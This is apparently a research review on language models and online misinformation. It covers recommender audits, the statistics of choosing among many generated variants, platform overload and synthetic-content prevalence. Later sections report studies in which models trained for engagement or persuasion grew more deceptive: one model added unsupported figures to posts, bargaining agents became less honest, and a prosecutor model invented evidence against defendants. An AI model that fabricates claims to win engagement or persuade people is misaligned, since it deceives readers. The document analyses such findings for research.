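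These results come from one model, and the instruction to share "the important parts" encouraged it to leave things out. Translation doesn't call for omissions, and it produces different errors. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one BBC story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story had changed to one in which a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion. Accuracy fell much more slowly with French than with Thai, and stricter instructions reduced the loss of accuracy. Gemini's library article mostly lost facts, whereas these translations also gained false ones, although the models hadn't been asked to embellish.

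### Models that choose posts

Language models can also affect selection by deciding which posts people see. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people. They divided the posts into 100 sets of 100 and asked each model to pick ten from each set. In the simplest condition, the models saw only the text of the posts. The instruction was either neutral ("rank these posts") or asked for posts that were, for example, popular, engaging, informative or controversial.

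With the neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts the models chose than among the rest. The chosen posts were also longer, by 14 to 40 characters depending on the instruction, and generally more negative and more opinionated.

Each of these traits explained little of the variation in what the models chose. Averaged over models and instructions, topic accounted for 4.4% of it, length for 2.9% and positive or negative tone for 1.4%. But a trait that explains little of the variation can still go with a large difference in reach. Suppose 30 posts in a set of 100 are about news, and a model picks ten posts, on average 5.5 about news and 4.5 from the other 70. News then makes up 55% of the chosen posts and 27% of the rest, a gap of about 28 points. Topic explains only about 3% of the variance, because most news posts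 still miss the top ten, but a news post has an 18% chance of being chosen, about three times the 6% chance for any other post.

The instruction given to the models changed how much a post's topic mattered. Topic explained 11.4% of the variance when the models looked for controversial posts but only 1.0% when they looked for popular ones. When they looked for informative posts, whether a post contained a link influenced them more. That might favour posts with sources, though a link can also lead to an unreliable site.

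*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit with posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, found a sharper contrast. All three models chose posts that were more toxic than average when asked for engaging ones and less toxic than average when asked for informative ones. The models favoured polarised posts under almost every instruction, including the neutral one. So a model may make its own writing politer but still pick out other people's hostile posts.

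Neither audit checked whether the chosen posts were true, so their results don't show selection for deception. Both also left out personalisation and user feedback, which a real feed would have. When Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues showed the models how many likes and retweets each post had received, the chosen posts averaged 7.8 likes, up from 2.8. When a language model has access to engagement counts, its choices may therefore reflect the audience's preferences as well as its own.

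Models may also favour synthetic text in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, such as products, where a person had described one and a model the other. The models chose the items with model-written descriptions more often than people did. If the same preference applies to posts, synthetic ones would gain reach whether or not they were deceptive.

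### Plain retelling and rewriting for attention

Most of the chain experiments asked models to summarise, rephrase or relay a text, and even small changes to such instructions can affect the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier telephone game that told models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The drift in these chains did not differ significantly from that in chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, though a larger experiment might have found a difference.

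A producer who wants reach is likely to ask a model for a more engaging version. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) describes a cautious article about "Covid-19 parties" in Washington State, where officials had first reported such gatherings and then retracted the claim. A model made the language emotional and urgent when asked for a more engaging version, and more neutral and factual when asked for a less engaging one. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), headlines rewritten for engagement gained exaggeration, emotional triggers and questions that withheld the answer. A control against clickbait made them more restrained. These are only examples, but they resemble what people did when researchers asked them to make news stories interesting.

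The effect on the transformation term depends on two rates. Let c be the share of accurate posts that become deceptive when a model retells them, and r the share of deceptive posts that become accurate. If every post leaves one retelling, so that there is no selection, then

new deceptive share = c + (1 − c − r) × old deceptive share

This has the same form as the line Perez and colleagues fitted, with intercept c and slope 1 − c − r. The deceptive share therefore moves towards c/(c + r). The table uses invented rates and starts from a feed in which 10% of posts are deceptive.

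| Instruction | Accurate posts that become deceptive (c) | Deceptive posts that become accurate (r) | Change after one retelling | Share after many retellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise plainly | 2% | 10% | +0.8 points | 17% |
| Make it more engaging | 10% | 2% | +8.8 points | 83% |

Even the plain summaries raise the deceptive share slightly. They correct deceptive posts at five times the rate at which they make accurate ones deceptive, but nine in ten posts are accurate to begin with, so the correction rate would have to be nine times the other rate to keep the deceptive share at 10%.

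None of these experiments measured c or r, but their results suggest what affects each rate. Dropping hedges and attributions raises c, even when the model is only summarising. Removing clickbait raises r for posts that mislead through an exaggerated headline or skewed emphasis. It does little for posts about invented events, because a calm, clear summary still reports the event as real.

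## Does cheaper generation make selection stronger or weaker?

A producer with a generator can make hundreds of variants in the time one used to take. More variants give a recommender more to choose from, and the best of a thousand usually draws more engagement than the best of ten. But the recommender still has to find the best one, largely by showing new posts to viewers, who have limited time. Generating more variants therefore strengthens selection up to a point and weakens it beyond that, unless someone can predict which variants will do well.

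### The best of many variants

Let a variant's appeal be the engagement it would draw if everyone saw it, and suppose that appeal is normally distributed. The table gives the expected appeal of the most appealing of N variants, in standard deviations above the mean. For the last column, suppose also that deceptiveness, measured in its own standard deviations above the mean, has a correlation of 0.2 with appeal. The most appealing variant's expected deceptiveness is then 0.2 times its expected appeal.

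| Variants (N) | Expected appeal of the best | Its expected deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.2 between appeal and deceptiveness is weak, since appeal would explain only 4% of the variation in deceptiveness. But going from 100 variants to 10,000 makes the winner about 50% more deceptive, even though nobody selected it for deceptiveness. If we count the most deceptive tenth of variants as deceptive, the winner has about a 21% chance of being deceptive with 100 variants and a 30% chance with 10,000.

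If accurate variants drew slightly more engagement than deceptive ones, a larger N would instead make the winner more accurate. Cheap generation magnifies the effect of any correlation between accuracy and engagement, and studies of reach on Facebook and X differ on whether that correlation is positive or negative.

How well the best variant scores depends on how much the variants differ, as well as how many there are. If generated variants differ half as much as human-made ones, the best of 10,000 is 1.93 of the human-made variants' standard deviations above the mean, which is worse than the best of 100 made by people. In the retelling chains of Perez and colleagues, language models drew different texts towards similar scores, which gives some reason to expect generated variants to be alike. A producer can counter this by changing the prompt or using several models.

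### Too few trial views

So far the calculation has assumed that someone knows each variant's appeal. In practice, a platform estimates it from a trial audience, and chance affects the result. Suppose the platform has V trial views in total and divides them equally among N variants. If the variance of the noise in a single view is σ², the error in each variant's average has variance σ²N/V. The variant with the best trial result then has an expected true appeal of

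e(N) ÷ √(1 + σ²N/V)

where e(N) is the expected appeal of the best of N from the table above. Noise spreads out the trial results, so the winning result is higher than e(N), by a factor of √(1 + σ²N/V). But on average only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²N/V) of that result is real, and multiplying everything together gives the formula.

The next table assumes, for illustration, 100,000 total trial views and a noise variance of 100 per view. That variance would be about right if 5% of viewers liked a typical post and the true like rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points across posts.

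| Variants (N) | Trial views each | True appeal of the trial winner | Its expected deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.39 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.16 | 0.23 |

Selection is strongest at around 300 variants. With 10,000 variants, each gets ten views, and the winner is on average less appealing than the winner among ten well-tested variants.

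Real tests are noisy even with far more views. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes 32,487 experiments in which the news site Upworthy tried different headlines and pictures for its articles. Each version averaged about 3,569 views, and 1.52% of viewers clicked. At those figures, chance alone typically moves a version's measured click rate by 0.2 percentage points. With a tenth of the views, it would move the rate by about 0.65 points, nearly half the average click rate.

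The deceptive share of a feed can rise even as selection weakens, because a recommender that chooses almost at random shows roughly the mix that producers upload. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, 10 of them deceptive, and producers add 200 generated posts, half of them deceptive. The deceptive share rises from 10% to 37% without any selection.

A noisy trial doesn't discourage producers from posting in bulk either. Suppose one video in a thousand becomes a hit, purely by luck. Someone who posts one video a day has a 3% chance of a hit within a month, while someone who posts twenty a day has a 45% chance. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), a speaker recalled YouTube tutorials that recommended this strategy for children's videos: "Just make them at scale and something will trend". The extra videos use up trial views that all producers share, so other people bear most of the loss.

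### A model of an overloaded platform

*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) examines what happens when every producer does this. Zou and Xu wrote it in October 2026, shortly after people began asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. Zou's team, which makes short videos professionally, used to spend five days on a five-minute science video. The team can now make three to five a day with Zou checking each one. Without quality checks, it could make twenty a day, about a hundred times its old output.

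In their model, good videos make up 5% of uploads at first. At that volume, the platform shows each upload to 100 people, promotes the better performers to a trial with 500, and promotes the best of those to one with 2,500. The total number of trial views at each stage is fixed, so each video gets fewer as uploads multiply. Nearly everything that reaches the top is good until uploads have tripled. If the added videos are all mediocre, good ones make up about 12% of the top group at ten times the original number of uploads, and 0.1% at a hundred times.

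Noise, as in the table above, and dilution both cause this decline. Dilution would worsen the results of even an accurate trial. Suppose 90% of good videos pass and only 10% of mediocre ones do. Good videos are then about 32% of those that pass if they are 5% of uploads, but less than 0.5% if they are 0.05% of uploads. Zou and Xu removed the dilution by letting good videos multiply as fast as the rest. At a hundred times the original uploads, the top group was still only 10% good.

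The platform could instead keep each video's trial as large as before and let trials take up more of its users' viewing time. But if trials took up 10% of viewing time at the start, they would take up all of it once uploads had grown tenfold.

The breaking point depends on assumptions that Zou and Xu chose for illustration. When they halved or doubled one setting at a time, the point at which good work fell below half of the top group ranged from three to forty times the original uploads. With three settings doubled in the platform's favour, it rose to between fifty and nearly two hundred times. Zou and Xu also have a stake in the answer, because they propose that trusted people should pick out the best work, and WeChat had invited Zou to test such a scheme.

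The case in Zou and Xu's model most relevant to deception is one in which producers design the added videos to pass the trial. A trial mostly measures the cover and the first few seconds, which a producer can polish without improving the rest. When all the added videos just passed, good ones fell to about 7% of the top group after uploads had only tripled. More trial views would not help, because producers had already selected the added videos to perform well on what the trial measures. The model is about quality, but the same problem arises if a false claim in the opening seconds keeps people watching.

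### Predicting the winners

The model assumes that a platform has no information about a video until people have watched it, which isn't true of real platforms. X's ranker, for example, predicts reactions to a new post from its author, its content and the results of earlier posts. Such predictions don't have to be very good to restore strong selection.

In the example with 10,000 variants and 100,000 trial views, suppose a model can predict appeal before posting, but its predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with true appeal. The platform gives 1,000 trial views to each of the 100 variants with the highest predictions. The winner's expected true appeal is then about 3.1, compared with 1.16 when all 10,000 variants share the views and 2.39 when a random 100 do. If deceptiveness and appeal have a correlation of 0.2, the winner's expected deceptiveness is about 0.62, higher than any deceptiveness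 value in the table of noisy trials.

In a 2024 study, Ye and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Upworthy's data. Using prediction alone, GPT-4 picked the best headline in only 38% of tests when simply asked, and a smaller model trained on past results did so in only 47%. Both beat chance, since most tests had four or five headlines, but Ye and colleagues concluded that no model of the time could replace an experiment.

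They then treated the model's prediction as an earlier trial, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 1,000 imaginary views with ten clicks. Their algorithm started from those figures and moved traffic towards the better headlines as real clicks came in. When little traffic was available, it earned 8 to 9% more clicks than Upworthy's usual method of running a test and then showing the winner. With more traffic, the advantage shrank to 4 or 5%. Prediction helps most when trial views are scarce, and cheap generation creates that scarcity.

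These simulations used past data and models that are now old. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* uses the same archive and also checks for a documented risk that Upworthy did not properly randomise some of its tests.

A producer can also run the selection privately by using a language model to simulate the audience and posting only the variants it rates highest. Because people never see the rejected variants, the fixed supply of trial views no longer limits how many can compete. Simulating people in more detail does not necessarily improve the predictions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) used simulated people to predict whether brands' tweets and marketing emails would draw high or low engagement. Personas with only basic demographic details did better than ones built from rich customer profiles. Developers can also train a generator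 on a simulated audience's ratings so that it produces likely winners directly.

Both methods restore selection, but only for engagement. If deception helped earlier posts get clicks, a model trained on those clicks will favour deceptive variants before anyone has seen them.

### When ordinary users have the tools

In the models above, producers compete only for views. Most people who use a writing assistant online have other aims, but the tools still change what they post.

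Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into groups of five on a purpose-built discussion site. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four AI tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or prompts for starting a conversation.

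All four tools led to longer comments and more dislikes. Comments averaged 29 words with the chat assistant, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. Participants rated the discussion less informative and of lower quality in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation prompts. The conversation prompts were the only tool that significantly increased a comment's chance of getting a reply, so a feed that ranks comments partly by replies could place these comments higher even though participants rated the discussion lower.

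The site had no recommender, so the experiment measured how the tools change supply and how people react, not what a ranked feed would do with the result. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) comes closer, using nearly a million LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. Undisclosed AI writing was associated with more reactions and comments, and with authors posting more. The study does not show that AI caused either, because people who work hard at building an audience may be more likely to use AI and would probably do well without it. But other producers can see only that the posts did well, which is enough to encourage imitation.

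### How much synthetic content do feeds carry?

Independent researchers know most about synthetic content that is also misleading. In October 2025, a group of fact-checkers and academics led by the non-profit Science Feedback collected 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports what professional fact-checkers found in a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country. Each post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so the results reflect what people saw rather than what producers uploaded. The third column of figures is the product of the first two.

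| Platform | Posts with a false or misleading claim | Share of those with AI-made images or video | Posts that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found | 0% |

These percentages come from searches for posts about health, migration, climate, national politics and the war in Ukraine, not from a whole feed, and half of the search terms often or mostly appear in misleading posts. On the other hand, the fact-checkers could count only AI material they recognised by eye, and they did not try to identify generated text. Only 16.5% of the misleading AI posts carried a visible label, so most viewers were not told where the images came from.

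Estimates of all synthetic content, misleading or not, are less reliable. The highest comes from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software and has a commercial interest in video made by people. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and had people review the first 500 videos it received. They classed 294 (59%) as "AI slop", meaning either videos with obviously generated pictures or low-quality compilations with clearly generated scripts and voices. For a new YouTube account, the figure was about 21% of the recommended short videos.

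Kapwing's definition of slop combines a judgement about origin with one about quality, and its test of a single new account is weak evidence of what regular users see. Its larger sample, of 10,742 TikTok videos found through popular tags, shows that the supply varies widely by topic. Reviewers classed as slop 57% of the children's videos, about a third of those on health, history and science, and under 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion.

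A New York Times review of children's feeds, published in The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), found what appeared to be AI visuals in over 40% of the short videos in one 15-minute session. The session followed a nursery-rhyme video, so it doesn't represent YouTube in general. Results also varied by platform in the study by Stanusch and colleagues, which found synthetic imagery in about a quarter of TikTok's top search results but only 13 such posts among Instagram's top results for the same hashtags.

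### What does it earn?

Nobody outside the platforms knows how much money synthetic content makes. In January 2026, the group that ran the European audit used a procedure under EU law to ask platforms how much revenue individual accounts had earned and whether particular posts had contributed to it. The group had received no reply by the time it published.

The audit therefore looked for public signs that accounts were receiving a share of advertising revenue. Of the accounts that regularly posted misinformation and were large enough to qualify, 81% appeared to receive a share on YouTube and 22% on Facebook, compared with 90% and 51% of credible accounts. Some of the misinformation accounts don't use AI, but the audit also describes a YouTube channel that posts only AI-generated content. In one video, a generated doctor, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", appears in a white coat in front of fake diplomas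 and claims that honey raises testosterone. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel had 27,800 subscribers and earned advertising money.

Low pay per view can drive out people who make expensive videos while those who post generated ones still profit. Zou and Xu cite a well-known TikTok creator whose pay from a fixed fund fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 cents as more creators joined. At the lower rate, a video that costs $100 to make needs four million views to break even, while a generated one that costs 10 cents needs 4,000.

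### Does demand limit misinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that cheap generation will make little difference. Extra supply spreads more misinformation only if there was a shortage before or if people wanted more than they could find. They see no evidence of either. False stories were already cheap to make, most went unnoticed, and a small group of highly active users consumed most of the rest. Those users want support for a broad narrative and aren't particular about which story provides it. Attention is also finite, and extra posts have no effect if nobody sees them.

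They add that producers have always found it harder to reach people than to make content. Because misinformation is so rare, they estimate that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to change the balance between the two. They limit the argument to rich democracies, which have the best data.

Several later findings support them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Producers of misleading posts still rely mostly on older methods. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied about 150,000 cases in which X users had written a corrective note about a misleading image or video. Real images with false descriptions made up 60% of the image cases, and AI-made images made up 16%.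 For video, the figures were 76% and 13%.

On the music streaming service Deezer, AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads but a small share of listening. In late 2025, Deezer was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and they accounted for about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that by October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000 a day, over half of all new tracks on peak days. Their share of streams was still only 1 to 3%. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams for such tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning the plays were faked to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks would be less than 0.5% of all streams.

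But Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations, so the figures don't show what a recommender would do with them. Listeners also don't necessarily avoid such music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully generated music, but according to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people have some in theirs.

On X, misleading AI posts get more attention than other misleading posts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of cases with the most engagement as among the image cases overall. For videos the ratio was 1.25. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts from 2023 to January 2025, 7.3% of which involved AI. The AI posts got about 12% more impressions and 16% more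 reposts than the others, after controlling for features of the post and the account. They came from accounts with fewer followers on average, which suggests that reaching people may be less of an obstacle than Simon and colleagues thought.

Both studies of X compare misleading posts with one another, so their results are compatible with a fixed demand for such posts. If people will view only ten misleading posts a week, AI versions could replace false captions without raising the total. Evidence that the total has grown is weaker. In the European audit, the share of posts with misleading claims rose between spring and October 2025 from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, the two platforms with the most AI-made misinformation. It stayed roughly stable on Facebook, X and Instagram. Part of the rise may come from the method, because Science Feedback had to do extra work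 to make the TikTok and YouTube data comparable.

The estimate of 20 to 100 also assumes that about 1 to 5% of content is misleading. If the share were 25%, as in the TikTok sample, misleading content would need only a threefold advantage to match the rest, but that sample deliberately covers topics that attract misinformation.

The demand argument applies less well outside politics. Dr. Navarro's viewers were probably looking for health advice, which millions of people want, and a generated doctor competes with real ones for their attention. Limited attention caps how many videos they watch, but it doesn't determine which ones.

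## Do generators become deceptive when they are optimised for an audience?

Besides choosing among a generator's outputs, a producer can train the generator on an audience's reactions, which makes whatever drew likes in one batch of posts more common in the next. Several teams have tested whether such training makes language models less accurate, and most found that it did. The size of the effect varied widely, and few of the tests involved real readers.

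### Rewarded and incidental deception

Training can make a generator more deceptive in two ways. Deception is rewarded if posts score higher because they deceive, as when a false claim about a cream sells more of it. It is incidental if the score rewards something else that deceptive posts tend to have, such as surprise. Suppose a post's score is

score = a × surprise + b × deceptiveness

The covariance that drives selection then splits in the same way:

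Cov(score, deceptiveness) = a × Cov(surprise, deceptiveness) + b × Var(deceptiveness)

The term with a is the incidental part, and the term with b is the rewarded part. In the earlier example of 100 posts, surprising posts left one more imitation than unsurprising ones and deception itself made no difference, so a is 1, b is 0 and the covariance is 0.045. If surprise made no difference but deception itself added half an imitation, the covariance would also be 0.045 (0.5 × 0.09). Telling the two cases apart requires correcting only the false part of a post and checking whether the score falls.

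A reward can encourage deception without referring to it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining agents that became less honest when researchers trained them only to increase their own gains, and stresses that nothing in the reward referred to deception. But lying about what an item is worth can directly increase the liar's gain, so some of this deception was probably rewarded in the sense used here.

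### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the training experiment that most resembles a social media feed. El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For the posts, they instructed the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

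The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles, and each character read both and liked one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the post that most characters preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the characters' comments on both posts. El and Zou then had the trained models write posts about 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check the posts for what they call disinformation.

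"Moloch's Bargain" reports that engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6% when Qwen was trained with text feedback. The engagement figure means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 points above even. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of Qwen's posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's disinformation rate fell.

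| Training | Qwen, 20 characters | Qwen, demographic profiles | Llama, 20 characters | Llama, demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% | 2.70% | 7.78% | 5.86% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% | 2.38% | 6.64% | 4.39% |
| Text feedback | 4.79% | 4.79% | 5.53% | 5.66% |

The columns for demographic profiles come from a second version of the experiment, in which El and Zou described each audience member only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Untrained models have not been optimised for either audience, so their rates should be about the same in both versions. They differ by 1.0 point for Qwen and 1.9 points for Llama, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Llama's fall of 2.25 points in the main version is barely larger than its 1.9-point difference. Only Qwen's rise under text feedback exceeds the noise in both versions.

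The other two tasks gave more consistent results in the main version, but the changes were small. GPT-4o flagged 0.91% of Qwen's sales pitches as misrepresentation before training and at most 1.43% after. For Llama, the share rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%. Campaign speeches with unsupported figures became more common in the main version but not, on average, with the demographic profiles. Populist language increased with both audiences. The headline election figures come from different models, since the 4.9-point gain in vote share was Llama's and the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's.

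### From 78 deaths to 80

The disinformation check flagged posts only for numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the article. It could therefore miss an invented quotation or flag correct arithmetic. El and Zou tested the check on ten posts with unsupported numbers and ten without, and it got nine of each right. That sample is too small to establish a false-alarm rate, which matters because false alarms in just 1% of posts would make up much of Qwen's starting rate.

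El and Zou's example shows how small the distortions can be. A news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the post gave the correct figure, and after text feedback, it put the toll at 80. That misstates the report only slightly, and "at least 78" doesn't rule out 80.

The characters saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not reward or punish a post for getting a number wrong. They may well have preferred posts with a number in them. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes push notifications for videos, reports that real users are much more likely to click when a notification mentions a pop idol or a specific number. Its developers chose not to train the generator directly on clicks because they worried that this would amplify the preference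 until the notifications no longer matched the videos. If Qwen's audience had a similar preference, the deception would be incidental. Training would have rewarded the presence of a number, and wrong numbers would have become more common because the generator did not always copy the right one.

The increase in deception also seems too small to be the main source of the gain. After text feedback, about 3 more posts in every 100 had an unsupported number. Even if each of those posts won all its comparisons instead of half, they would account for only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the posts, possibly their style.

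### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou tested only the sales task on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the gain carried over well to people. But the trained model misrepresented the product in only about three more pitches per thousand than the original did, so the result is almost no evidence about whether people prefer deceptive pitches.

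Simulated readers don't always match real ones this closely. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines in which one had clearly drawn more clicks. When asked which headline it would click, an untuned version of Qwen3-8B picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, picked the winner 72.1% of the time when asked which had the higher click rate. Qwen3-8B reached 86.5% after training on records of real clicks. Before that training, it favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less often. A generator optimised for the untuned model's choices would presumably learn to write questions, and a test on the same simulated audience would wrongly count this as a success.

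*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used real clicks to train AdLlama, a model that writes ad text. Meta first trained another model to predict which text would get more clicks, using past Facebook ads that were identical except for their text. It then trained AdLlama to write text that this model scored highly, with a penalty for length because AdLlama otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

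For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions from either AdLlama or an earlier generator that imitated good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, and advertisers who had it created 18.5% more variants. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads became less accurate. Checking the published ads could also have missed false claims in the suggestions, because advertisers knew the product and could reject or edit suggestions before running them. Meta also trained the model only once, on old data, whereas a producer on a feed can retrain after every batch of posts.

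### Training for persuasion

The largest study of optimised models with a real audience measured persuasion rather than engagement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and on a subset its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

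About 81% of the claims were accurate, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitate the most persuasive past conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
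| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Tell the largest Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The team chose among possible replies with a model trained to predict changes of opinion. Selecting from many variants this way, as a producer might by having a simulated audience rate drafts, lowered accuracy without changing the generator. The imitation result is surprising because El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also trains on past winners, and Qwen added more unsupported numbers after it in the main version. One difference is that El and Zou's models imitated their own best posts, while the Llama models imitated conversations that included other models' work. Learning from a more accurate model could raise accuracy regardless of what the selection favours.

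Hackenburg and colleagues traced persuasion mainly to the number of checkable claims a model made. Instructions to use facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. With those instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across the whole study, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

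The inaccuracy seems incidental to the persuasion. Models told to fabricate were no more persuasive, and after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones helped. The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, too small a change to be likely to affect persuasion much even if lies worked well.

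These conversations differed from a feed in ways that probably matter. They lasted nine minutes on average, and participants were paid to hold them, so a model had time to present twenty claims and answer objections. A post may get a few seconds from someone who can scroll past. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same models. A feed also rewards reactions whether or not anyone changes their mind, so training a generator on likes encourages it to add one striking figure more than to pile up evidence.

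Training can raise fabrication far more than this when it continues for longer against a simulated listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for increasing the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify. When the juror started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The trained models also invented more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

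At least some of this deception was probably rewarded. Across 8,800 games, misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, after controlling for the case and the experimental set-up, though logical argument was also associated with success. When Wei and colleagues penalised misleading or coercive tactics, the models used them less than half as often but improved much less at persuasion. That may be because deception had been helping them persuade, but Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the models failed to find good honest arguments.

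They also asked the models whether evidence the models had invented was real. As training went on, the models accepted more of it as real, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. After being trained to recognise fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly but used misleading tactics about as often as before. A generator can therefore deceive readers without lying in the ordinary sense, and it may still make claims that it can recognise as false.

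### Rewriting for a language-model ranker

Repeated rewriting can also optimise content for an audience without training the generator. Website owners increasingly rewrite pages so that AI search tools will cite them, and *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many of them do so. The simulation began with documents on 20 queries in each of six domains, from shopping to news. In each of 20 rounds, a Gemini model ranked the documents for each query. A statistical model then compared 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of quotations, and picked the five that best distinguished the top tenth of documents. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to match those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts.

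A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues calculated what they call quality-ranking alignment, the rank correlation between this score and a document's closeness to the winning features. A value of 1 would mean that documents closer to the winning features always had higher quality scores, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

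| Domain | Alignment, start → end | Mean quality, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
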